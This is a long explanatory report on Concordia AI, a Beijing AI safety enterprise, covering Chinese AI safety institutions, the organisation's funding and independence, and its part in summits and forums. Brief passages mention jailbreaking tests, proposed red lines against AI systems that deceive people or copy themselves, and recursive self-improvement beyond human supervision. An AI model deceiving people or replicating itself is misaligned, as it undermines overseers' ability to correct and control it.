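# Concordia AI and the role of Chinese AI safety consultancies in international governance dialogue

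## What an AI safety consultancy in China is, and who else works on AI safety there

Concordia AI is a private organisation in Beijing that studies the risks of advanced AI, tests models for them, and explains Chinese AI safety policy to foreign governments, researchers and companies. Journalists have called it an AI safety consultancy, meaning a private body that provides advice, research or testing on such risks. It now prefers to be called a "social enterprise", meaning an organisation that sells services or raises funds for a public purpose. *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of its founder by the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), uses the same term. Social enterprise is not a distinct legal form in China, so outsiders can infer little about the organisation's ownership or funding from the label. Most other organisations working on AI safety in China belong to the state or depend on it.

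Concordia AI owes much of its foreign audience to an American debate about whether to restrain AI development. President Donald Trump has claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake America on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a slowdown and written that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". Concordia AI disputes the premise that Brian Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, worded as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?"

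That wording is Tse's own, not a quotation from anyone who holds the view, and Trump's argument doesn't depend on it. A government may be very worried about AI accidents and still refuse to slow down first. So foreigners want to know how seriously people in China take the dangers and whether Beijing would slow down if Washington did. American researchers raised both questions with Concordia AI in autumn 2026, when its staff toured American companies and briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters, as Maxwell reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

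Few of the people asking could look up the answers, because much of the evidence is in Chinese-language ministry reports, draft standards and posts on the messaging platform WeChat. One of the most important words in these sources also has no single English equivalent.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from these models, chiefly through help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or through loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Americans argue about whether loss of control could threaten humanity. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers, by contrast, largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

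Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. American companies use these models too. Maxwell notes that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, and users can train the safeguards away. Chinese companies' testing before release therefore matters even to people who never deal with those companies.

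The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that it forms part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern runaway systems, hacking, or political control over what chatbots write, and often several of these together. Translators have to pick one English word. When the Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for oversight systems for AI *anquan*, the official English version used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had used "security", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year. English readers would notice a change of emphasis even though the Chinese word was the same.

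Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives more weight to the ambiguity in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee argues that China's main debate is between control and speed, where control means the Party's command over information, data and social order. When Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control, Lee asks whose control that would be.

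Diplomats sort international talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed on a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, though Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down. Their officials had already met to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and by that November the two governments had agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) therefore errs in describing the 2026 talks as the countries' first AI dialogue.

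In Track 1.5 dialogue, officials meet with private experts. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a meeting that fits this definition, although the organisers did not use the label. More than 70 academics, company staff, foreign delegates and embassy science officials met in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 to discuss how to test frontier models and recognise one another's standards.

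Track 2 dialogues exclude officials. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run one, and its members have compiled parallel glossaries of AI terms, which are useful because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". These dialogues can last for years; by July 2026, R. David Edelman had spent seven years in one on AI and national security, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

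### Who controls the organisations

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* is a good starting point. It surveys government-linked Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), government offices that test advanced models. The survey predates the national network that China later presented abroad, and it deliberately excludes private organisations. The table adds the missing groups.

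| Organisation | Who controls or backs it | Its part in AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tests models, writes reports on risk | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee | National standards body, with supervision by the Cyberspace Administration | Writes AI safety standards and risk frameworks | Lee |
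| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Builds models and safety tests | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed | Builds models, brings Chinese and foreign scientists together | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | Policy research and dialogues | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
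| Municipal safety institutes | Beijing and Shanghai local governments | Safety and governance research | Concordia AI |
| Company safety teams | The AI developers | Internal testing, mostly unpublished | Lee |
| Concordia AI | Private | Research, testing, advice and briefings | SCAI |

CAICT probably has the most direct influence over companies, because it leads the AI Industry Alliance, a trade group that many of them belong to. It has tested AI products since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and violations of "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and hostility to humans, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* interprets these checks as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. Companies take part at least partly because a good score helps them sell. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*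 describes the 2026 round, which covers products from coding models to AI smartphones. All of this is *anquan* testing, and only a small part of it concerns frontier risk.

TC260's frameworks are voluntary, but they carry weight because the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, backs them. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the regulator uses the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence without introducing new binding law.

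The laboratories mainly build AI, and safety is a smaller part of their work. The Shanghai laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry and make technical advances, but its researchers also wrote SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions, some of which test whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. BAAI has contributed more as a host, and its annual conference has included a safety forum with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The survey finds Peng Cheng Lab, whose director has warned of severe AI accidents, a less suitable partner for foreigners because of its close links to the Chinese military.

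Outsiders can see less of the safety work inside companies. Seventeen companies promised in December 2024 to fund dedicated safety teams, and DeepSeek reportedly tests its own models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Lee accepts that this work is real but thinks a Chinese developer worries first about breaking content rules, since it could lose its business over politically sensitive output.

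Lee judges more broadly that the people in China who concern themselves with frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee's employer is not a neutral observer of China, but Concordia AI's own review partly supports this judgement. The cyberspace regulators hold the power to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. Developers must give them access to the model before release, and both the provincial and the national office must approve it. By the end of 2024 developers had registered 302 systems in this way. The checks focus on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and the bodies best known to foreign safety researchers do not run them.

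Foreign-based groups also organise dialogues with Chinese experts, often with a Chinese partner. The Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on AI dangers; BAAI co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, started a forum on AI and biology the same year. These groups leave when a meeting ends, whereas Concordia AI operates under Chinese law and needs workable relations with Chinese institutions all year round. This gives it better access but also more to lose from saying something unwelcome.

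### CnAISDA, the national network

China had no national AI safety institute when other governments began to link theirs. It had signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. But it was not among the ten members that launched an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco a year later, though some Chinese experts attended individual meetings. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or Beijing had been too slow to name an institute.

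The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) filled the gap in February 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris. It first appeared as an English-only website with broken links and no named director. It launched publicly on 11 February at an official side event organised by the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's governance institute, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The event's theme was progress in AI technology and its application. The network's Chinese name puts development before safety, which suited a summit that many Chinese attendees felt had moved from safety towards development and innovation, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

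CnAISDA has eight founding members. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts them by type:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- state-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- government-affiliated think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

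No AI company is on the list. Neither are the two municipal institutes, nor Concordia AI.

The network can hold meetings, pool its members' expertise and give foreign institutes a point of contact. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed its launch alongside more concrete Chinese talk of catastrophic risk, at a time when Beijing was also pushing AI hard as a source of growth. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged the network more a platform for engagement than a system of supervision, and not yet equipped for significant research, testing or policy work of its own. Several of its members test models, but they did so before the network existed. The network claimed government backing, but Concordia AI observed in early 2025 that no government representative had yet confirmed this in public.

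CnAISDA's standing has remained unclear. Geopolitechs forecast that a new international organisation under Chinese leadership would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China did launch a governance body in July 2026, as reported in Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). But the forecast looks at most half right so far, because CnAISDA organised the closed-door evening of 18 July that same week, and the evening's hosts still described it as "representing China".

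### How many such consultancies there are

Concordia AI may be the only organisation of its kind in China, but nobody has shown this. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* counted only government-linked institutions, so it doesn't settle the question. Concordia AI's own surveys of the field describe ministries, laboratories, companies and professors at length. The closest thing to another private adviser in its review of 2024 is an unnamed Chinese consulting company that had published an explanation of the model registration process. Many firms may sell advice on getting a chatbot past the regulator. That advice concerns AI *anquan*, but it is quite different from assessing whether a model could help build a weapon, or telling a foreign ministry what a Politburo speech implies.

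Concordia AI is private, but it does at least some of its work with CAICT, a ministry's think tank. In March 2024 the two issued a joint call for examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. An organisation with different partners might have different access and give a different account.

Concordia AI is the only well-documented Chinese AI safety consultancy, so generalising about such consultancies as a class is risky. Its invitations abroad may reflect the skills and contacts of a few people more than an established role for such organisations in Chinese society, and other groups may not have the same freedom to work. Foreign officials and companies also cannot easily compare its account of Chinese caution with that of another Chinese organisation. To check the account, they have to read the Chinese documents themselves or turn to outside analysts such as Lee, who read much of the same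 material and are less reassured by it.

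## Concordia AI's own record: founding, services, clients and funding

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing, probably in 2019 or 2020. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from late 2025, he gave no year but placed the founding around the time he was helping BAAI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. BAAI published its principles in May 2019. Outsiders still called the organisation Concordia Consulting in October 2023, but by May 2024 it was Concordia AI. Its Chinese name is 安远AI (*Anyuan AI*). The first character also begins *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), and the second means "far".

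### People, offices and legal form

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI, according to SCAI. By his own account, he began in AI about ten years before the interview, at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up. He then moved to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford University. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2 and on their likely social effects. He also translated the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, into Chinese. Staff of Concordia AI, which he founded, briefed OpenAI in autumn 2026, about seven years after he advised the company.

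Kwan Yee Ng is the organisation's other public face. According to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, she studied international relations at the London School of Economics and took a master's degree at Peking University. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and then worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of US-China relations. At Concordia AI she has managed work with the United Nations, the AI summits and Track 2 dialogues. Maxwell reported that by November 2026 she oversaw all of the organisation's international safety and governance work.

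Both of them spent time in Oxford's AI research circles before they explained China to foreigners. Concordia AI's early work brought foreign ideas to China. It ran what its staff described as China's first lecture series on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and other Western researchers spoke, and staff translated English writing on alignment into Chinese to publicise the lectures. Concordia AI's first long English report on China followed in October 2023.

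Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to GovAI's profile of Tse. Its staff is probably small, though neither that profile nor those by SCAI and Oxford AIGI give a headcount. In early 2025 Concordia AI published its newsletter late because it was busy with the Paris summit and other research. Between May and October 2026 only two people, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, signed the newsletter's regular briefs.

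Concordia AI's legal form is harder to establish. It is described as a "social enterprise", and the Bush China Foundation, an American body that works on relations with China, calls it a "startup", but neither label shows whether it is registered as a company or a nonprofit. The Singapore office may or may not be a separate legal entity. Companies and charities in China face different rules on donations and reporting, so a reader who wants to know who can influence Concordia AI would need to start with its registration.

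### What it produces and for whom

In the podcast interview Tse sorted the work into three kinds: advice on policy and standards, work with AI developers, and international dialogue.

Policy advice is the part of Concordia AI's work that outsiders see least. Tse said that the organisation takes part in national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies, but outsiders usually can't identify such advice in the documents that others draft. Its advice to international bodies is more visible. Concordia AI's *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, an advert for a post in Singapore, mentions its comments on an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI and a collaboration with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing. Applicants needed professional Mandarin and experience of writing policy analysis in English, skills that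 match what the organisation offers its foreign readers.

Tse said that Concordia AI helps leading Chinese laboratories and companies write safety frameworks and adopt good practice. He gave the example of a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, which Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI staff also contributed to a companion report on tests of more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. These publications give developers a procedure to follow and other researchers results to check. They provide little evidence about paid advice, since a co-author isn't necessarily a client. Concordia AI also runs its own public platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models and launched the second version in July 2026.

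The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is for foreigners who follow Chinese policy but can't read the originals or don't have time to. Its writers aimed for one issue a month in early 2025, but by autumn 2026 they were publishing roughly every two weeks, on subjects such as export controls on AI, expert drafts of an AI law and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The readership seems modest. The most popular post on Concordia AI's list from May to October 2026, about the safety of open-weight models, had 35 likes. Likes are a poor measure of influence, though, because one reader in a foreign ministry may matter more than many casual readers.

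The *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover the same topics at greater length. Editions appeared in October 2023, in spring 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026, the last with an interactive website. Concordia AI has also published a survey of AI safety in Singapore.

Concordia AI brings these audiences together at events. In July 2024 it hosted a forum on frontier AI safety at WAIC in Shanghai, with speakers including Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu (Concordia AI, 2024). It held another at WAIC in 2026. These forums let Chinese developers and officials hear foreign scientists without leaving the country, and let the foreign scientists meet them in person.

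### One report and its readers

It is unclear whether anyone commissioned or paid for Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* series. Ng explained the motive for it in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast from Carnegie Council, an American nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs. She said that after the launch of ChatGPT, some influential people presented AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. The report was meant to examine how much China did care and whether it would act.

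Concordia AI's staff gathered Chinese regulations, research papers, expert statements, company policies and opinion surveys for the report. The first edition ran to about 160 pages. In its summary, they concluded that the government had powerful regulatory tools but was not yet using them against frontier risks. They found that companies had been mostly passive, and that the safety tests companies described dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content. They also found that evidence on public opinion was thin and out of date.

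Many people probably learned of these findings secondhand. Introducing its podcast, the Carnegie Council told listeners that AI safety was "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated", and that the government and the AI community were working to tackle the risks. The introduction left out nearly all of the first edition's caution. In October 2024, Ng (2024) presented that year's edition in *AI Policy in China*, a short talk published by FAR.AI, an American safety research group. The report also covered company practice and technical research, but she had time only for government policy.

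The 2025 edition reached listeners of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Its host, Nathan Labenz, said he had never been to China and claimed no expertise in its politics. After talking to Tse, he concluded that people who use China to justify reckless plans should bear the burden of proof. That view is reasonable, and he added that the conversation would not be the final word, but he was relying on Tse's account and on reports that Tse's organisation had helped to write.

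Both podcasts and Ng's talk rest on the same research by the same small group, so they are not three independent sources. Journalists can add caveats when they report this material. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) took its paper counts from the July 2026 edition but warned that they measure published research, not money or jobs.

### Money and clients

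Outside accounts contain very little about Concordia AI's finances. The profiles by GovAI, SCAI and Oxford AIGI name no donors or paying clients and give no income figures. The Bush China Foundation writes that Tse has advised some of the world's leading AI firms and think tanks, but doesn't name them. Maxwell, citing Politico, writes that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI. OpenAI hosted a briefing, but neither activity makes a company a client.

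*Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, a 2025 Concordia AI job listing on an effective altruism website, gives a salary of US$76,000 to $108,000 for a post based mainly in Beijing and includes consulting among the team's activities. The listing is an AI-written summary of the original advert, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, Concordia AI has a fairly dependable income and sells at least some advice.

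Chinese groups like Concordia AI usually struggle to raise money. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to him, philanthropy is scarce and commercial safety providers depend on finding customers. Chinese donors do give a lot overall. Social organisations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, about three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but nobody has separated out the share for AI safety.

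Foreign grants are possible but awkward. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit that wants to fund work in the country must either register an office there or file a temporary project through a Chinese partner, in which case the money has to pass through the partner's bank account. An office in Singapore might make foreign grants simpler, at least for work done outside China, though this is a guess about how Concordia AI could operate.

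The source of the money matters because different funders would create different temptations. A Chinese developer that paid for advice, or a corporate donor, might not welcome a poor safety rating. A foreign foundation that cares about AI risk would have no reason to protect Chinese companies, but it might be pleased to hear that cooperation with China is possible.

Labenz suggested FAR.AI as the closest Western counterpart to Concordia AI. Tse agreed that their missions were similar but said Concordia AI was more involved in national policy and standards. FAR.AI is much easier to examine. Its page *We are committed to transparency* provides tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and a consulting policy, which says it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main backers, including Coefficient Giving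 and Schmidt Sciences. The comparison is a little unfair, because American law requires tax-exempt groups to make their returns public. But FAR.AI disclosed its consulting policy and main funders voluntarily, and Concordia AI could do the same unless its funders or Chinese partners objected.

### How independent it is

Tse calls Concordia AI an "independent social enterprise". Wendell Wallach, who hosted the Carnegie Council podcast and has known Tse for many years, also introduced it as independent. The word could mean only that no ministry owns the organisation, or it could mean that no ministry can affect what it publishes. The second claim is much larger, and outsiders can't easily check it.

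Concordia AI has close ties to the state. According to GovAI's profile, Tse advises WAIC on AI governance and sits on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, the trade group led by CAICT. He also gives advice on AI to a think tank under the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for Chinese scientific societies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a national group on AI safety standards. One of his deputies in the group comes from CAICT and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhou's laboratory co-wrote the risk framework with Concordia AI, and he spoke at its 2026 forum.

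None of this proves that anybody tells Concordia AI what to write, but the organisation could lose much of its access by offending a handful of people, and its staff must know this without an official warning them. A 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law adds to the pressure by stating that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Whether that clause binds Concordia AI directly depends on its legal form, but any organisation in Beijing has to work within the Party's limits on public criticism.

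Concordia AI wants China and the West to cooperate on AI safety, and that mission would bias it even if officials left it alone. Tse warned in a *Time* op-ed that American disbelief in Chinese caution was giving cover to a "reckless race to the bottom". Concordia AI can sincerely hold this view and still have an interest in others sharing it, because Americans would have much less use for the dialogues it runs if they decided that China was indifferent to AI safety.

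The first reason to trust Concordia AI is that it publishes disappointing news, which a propaganda outlet would have little reason to do. Its *AI Safety in China #24* pointed out that an official white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways AI might help people build weapons or launch cyberattacks. The same issue reported that most coding models in a Chinese test lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 WAIC noted that a ministerial meeting had produced no immediate results and that the meeting's significance was unclear.

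These criticisms are mild, however. The finding about coding models came from a state-affiliated think tank, so Concordia AI took little risk in repeating it. Its remarks on the white paper and the ministerial meeting count for more because they were its own judgements, but they concern gaps and vagueness. A harder test would be to write that officials had ignored a serious danger, or that political censorship was diverting resources from work on frontier risk. Lee, whose organisation operates in Washington, can make such arguments without worrying about access to Chinese ministries.

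Readers can also check much of what Concordia AI writes. Its newsletter gives people's names in Chinese characters and often links to both the English and Chinese versions of an official text, so anyone who reads Chinese can find out whether a quotation is accurate. The links are less useful for judging whether the selection is representative, because a newsletter could quote ten cautious speeches accurately and omit a hundred about growth.

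Foreign colleagues provide another check. Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues (2026) list Ng in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, alongside researchers from Stanford, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere. Tse is still affiliated with GovAI and helps steer an international scientific exchange on AI safety. Misleading people could damage both men's reputations abroad, and their co-authors are well placed to notice technical mistakes. But many of those colleagues have never worked in Chinese politics and may know no better than Labenz did whether a particular committee in Beijing has any power. Many also want the cooperation that Concordia AI promotes.

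Concordia AI's published replies to such doubts are mostly indirect. Asked what set his organisation apart, Tse mentioned its Asian perspective and its combination of academia, industry and policy. He presented its role in national standards as a strength. That role makes Concordia AI a useful source on how the standards came about, but it also makes it harder for the organisation to judge them freely. Its evidence on what Chinese documents contain deserves a good deal of trust, but its view of how much those documents matter inside the government needs more support from other sources.

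The most useful disclosure would be a list of the AI developers that pay Concordia AI, because it also publishes safety tests of developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Readers could then see whether it was rating its own customers or their competitors. It could also name its largest donors and the share of income each provides, give the legal form of both offices, and state whether any official or partner reviews its publications before release. None of these disclosures would reveal informal pressure. The best evidence on that would be a case in which Concordia AI reported a serious government failure before Chinese officials had acknowledged it.

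## The record of meetings: summits, forums, unofficial dialogues and briefings to companies

Since late 2023 Concordia AI has addressed ministers, hosted forums in Shanghai and Singapore, helped write an international scientific report and briefed American AI companies. It is mostly easy to establish who organised and attended these events, but much harder to find out whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

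The table lists the main events at which Concordia AI's presence is on record. Most entries come from its own newsletter. Concordia AI depends on its contacts and so has an interest in looking well connected, though other guests could easily contradict a false claim about a public summit. Three entries come from other sources. Maxwell reported the briefing at OpenAI, SGInnovate announced the January session in Singapore in *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026), and Casper and Mindermann (2026) name Tse in *Singapore Consensus 2026* as one of 14 people who steered the work behind a scientific exchange that May.

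| Date | Event | Convener | Concordia AI's role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | British government | Tse attended by invitation | Concordia AI |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korean and British governments | Tse spoke in the ministers' session | Concordia AI |
| July 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, Shanghai | Concordia AI | Host | Concordia AI |
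| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | French government | Participant | Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai | Safe AI Forum and Chinese partners | Tse took part and signed the statement | Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | AI Safety and Governance Forum, Shanghai | Concordia AI | Host | Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | Workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, Shanghai | Concordia AI and five partners | Co-host | Concordia AI |
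| January 2026 | Session on frontier AI safety, Singapore | Concordia AI, with Singaporean state support | Host | SGInnovate |
| May 2026 | International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Singaporean organisers | Tse on the steering committee | Casper and Mindermann |
| July 2026 | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, Shanghai | Concordia AI | Host | Concordia AI |
| October 2026 | Briefing at OpenAI, San Francisco | OpenAI (as host) | Gave the briefing | Maxwell |

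### The AI summits

Tse took Concordia AI's first report on China to Bletchley Park and shared it with other guests. Wu Zhaohui, then China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries more of a say. China then signed the summit's declaration on frontier AI alongside Western governments. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report presents this as evidence that dialogue between China and the West "can yield meaningful results". But officials negotiate such texts, and there is no sign that Tse contributed to this one.

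Tse had a more visible part in Seoul in May 2024. The organisers invited ten academic and civil society bodies, including Concordia AI, and he spoke in a session on how countries could cooperate on safety testing and research. In his remarks, which Concordia AI published, he started from the interim International AI Safety Report. The report had concluded that general-purpose AI might develop in very different ways, some of them very bad, even in the near future. Given that uncertainty, he thought governments should apply the precautionary principle, acting against a serious danger before there is proof of it.

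Tse first asked governments to agree on red lines, meaning risks that no country should tolerate. He took his examples from the Bletchley declaration, which covers disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and from a recent meeting of scientists in Beijing, whose five red lines included AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. He then called for a network covering all the main centres of AI development, including China, to test models continuously for signs that they were nearing a red line. He also wanted countries to agree in advance what should happen after a model crossed a threshold, such as compulsory human oversight until the developer could show that the model was safe.

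Tse told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded laboratories in China already tested models for cybersecurity threats and for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). He added that several academic groups were studying model autonomy and misuse in chemistry and biology. The two papers that Concordia AI cited for the scientific misuse work had authors from Microsoft Research Asia, Yale and the US National Institutes of Health as well as Chinese universities, so they are better evidence of international collaboration than of a Chinese testing programme.

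The ministers' statement from Seoul mentioned thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, which is close to Tse's idea. But officials usually settle most of such a text before ministers arrive, so his speech probably came too late to affect it. China did not sign the statement.

Concordia AI's part in the next two summits is less clear. It took part in the Paris summit of February 2025, but the main Chinese initiative there was the launch of CnAISDA, to which Concordia AI does not belong. Its best-documented link to the India summit of February 2026 is the International AI Safety Report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) describes a session at which Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the report, discussed it with a panel that included Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute.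 When asked what had changed in a year, Bengio cited the rapid rise of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

### Writing the International AI Safety Report

Kwan Yee Ng's work on the International AI Safety Report is probably Concordia AI's most substantial contribution to an international text, since writers decide which evidence to include and how to word it. She belonged to the writing group for the 2024 interim version, and Rismani and colleagues still listed her among the writers in 2026. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the 2026 edition, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), and readers can't tell from a list of names which passages she wrote. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so even a writer who shaped a whole chapter would not have written policy.

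In Seoul, Tse asked the report's writers to add chemistry to the biology in their section on dual-use science, which is research that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had a section on biological and chemical attacks. Tse may have contributed to this, particularly since a colleague was in the writing group. But chemical weapons are an obvious addition, and other reviewers may well have asked for it too.

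### United Nations work

Concordia AI has engaged with the UN mostly through individuals. Zhang Linghan, Zeng Yi and Ruimin He, all members of the UN's advisory body on AI, spoke at Concordia AI's 2024 forum in Shanghai. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, spoke at the 2026 forum. Tse and his colleagues also appeared at events around the General Assembly in New York that autumn.

The UN's own process has since grown much larger. In July 2026 it brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Organisations and governments sent in more than 1,500 submissions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own AI capacity. Concordia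 AI's concern with safety is therefore more common among these groups than among governments. It is unclear whether Concordia AI made a submission.

Tse is also not always recognised in these circles. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* covers a panel on governing advanced AI that included Tse, a European Commission adviser and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. The write-up lists Tse's role as "not specified" and includes a guess that he works on AI safety.

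### Hosting in Shanghai and Singapore

Concordia AI has the most control over the forums it hosts at WAIC, because it can choose the topics and speakers. Its forum on 5 July 2024 covered safety research, testing, guidance for developers and international cooperation, and included a discussion of the limits of current safety methods. The speakers included Bengio, Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

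In July 2025 Concordia AI hosted another forum. It also worked with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres to host a smaller workshop on how countries could spot and manage an AI crisis. The workshop's participants came from Asia, Europe and the Americas and met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Concordia AI called the July 2026 event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, adding AI agents to the title. It names five of the speakers: Bengio, Zhou, Gill, Xue Lan of Tsinghua's governance institute, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. The group suited an organisation that works between governments and laboratories, because Zhou runs a laboratory that builds models, Xue studies Chinese policy from inside a leading university, and Nelson knows how an American administration handles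 AI.

The speakers discussed open-weight models, global AI governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, possibly faster than people can supervise. Open weights are an awkward topic for a Chinese host, since China's leading developers release many of their models this way. Concordia AI published an article in September on whether such releases are safe. At the conference, it also publicised its own work, including its new report on China and its updated risk-monitoring platform.

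Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time that month, so Concordia AI's forum was part of a politically important event. The forum was one of 158, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). AI safety and governance made up a fairly stable share of earlier programmes. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on these subjects in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when WAIC held over 100 smaller forums in all.

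Outside visitors to the 2026 conference heard less about recursive self-improvement from the people they met. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, reported that contacts close to the regulators understood safety mainly as security and control of information, while the laboratories treated it as compliance with rules. He found loss of control largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were starting to pay attention to it. Graylin concluded that proposals about runaway AI would probably make no progress in China, but that joint work against criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

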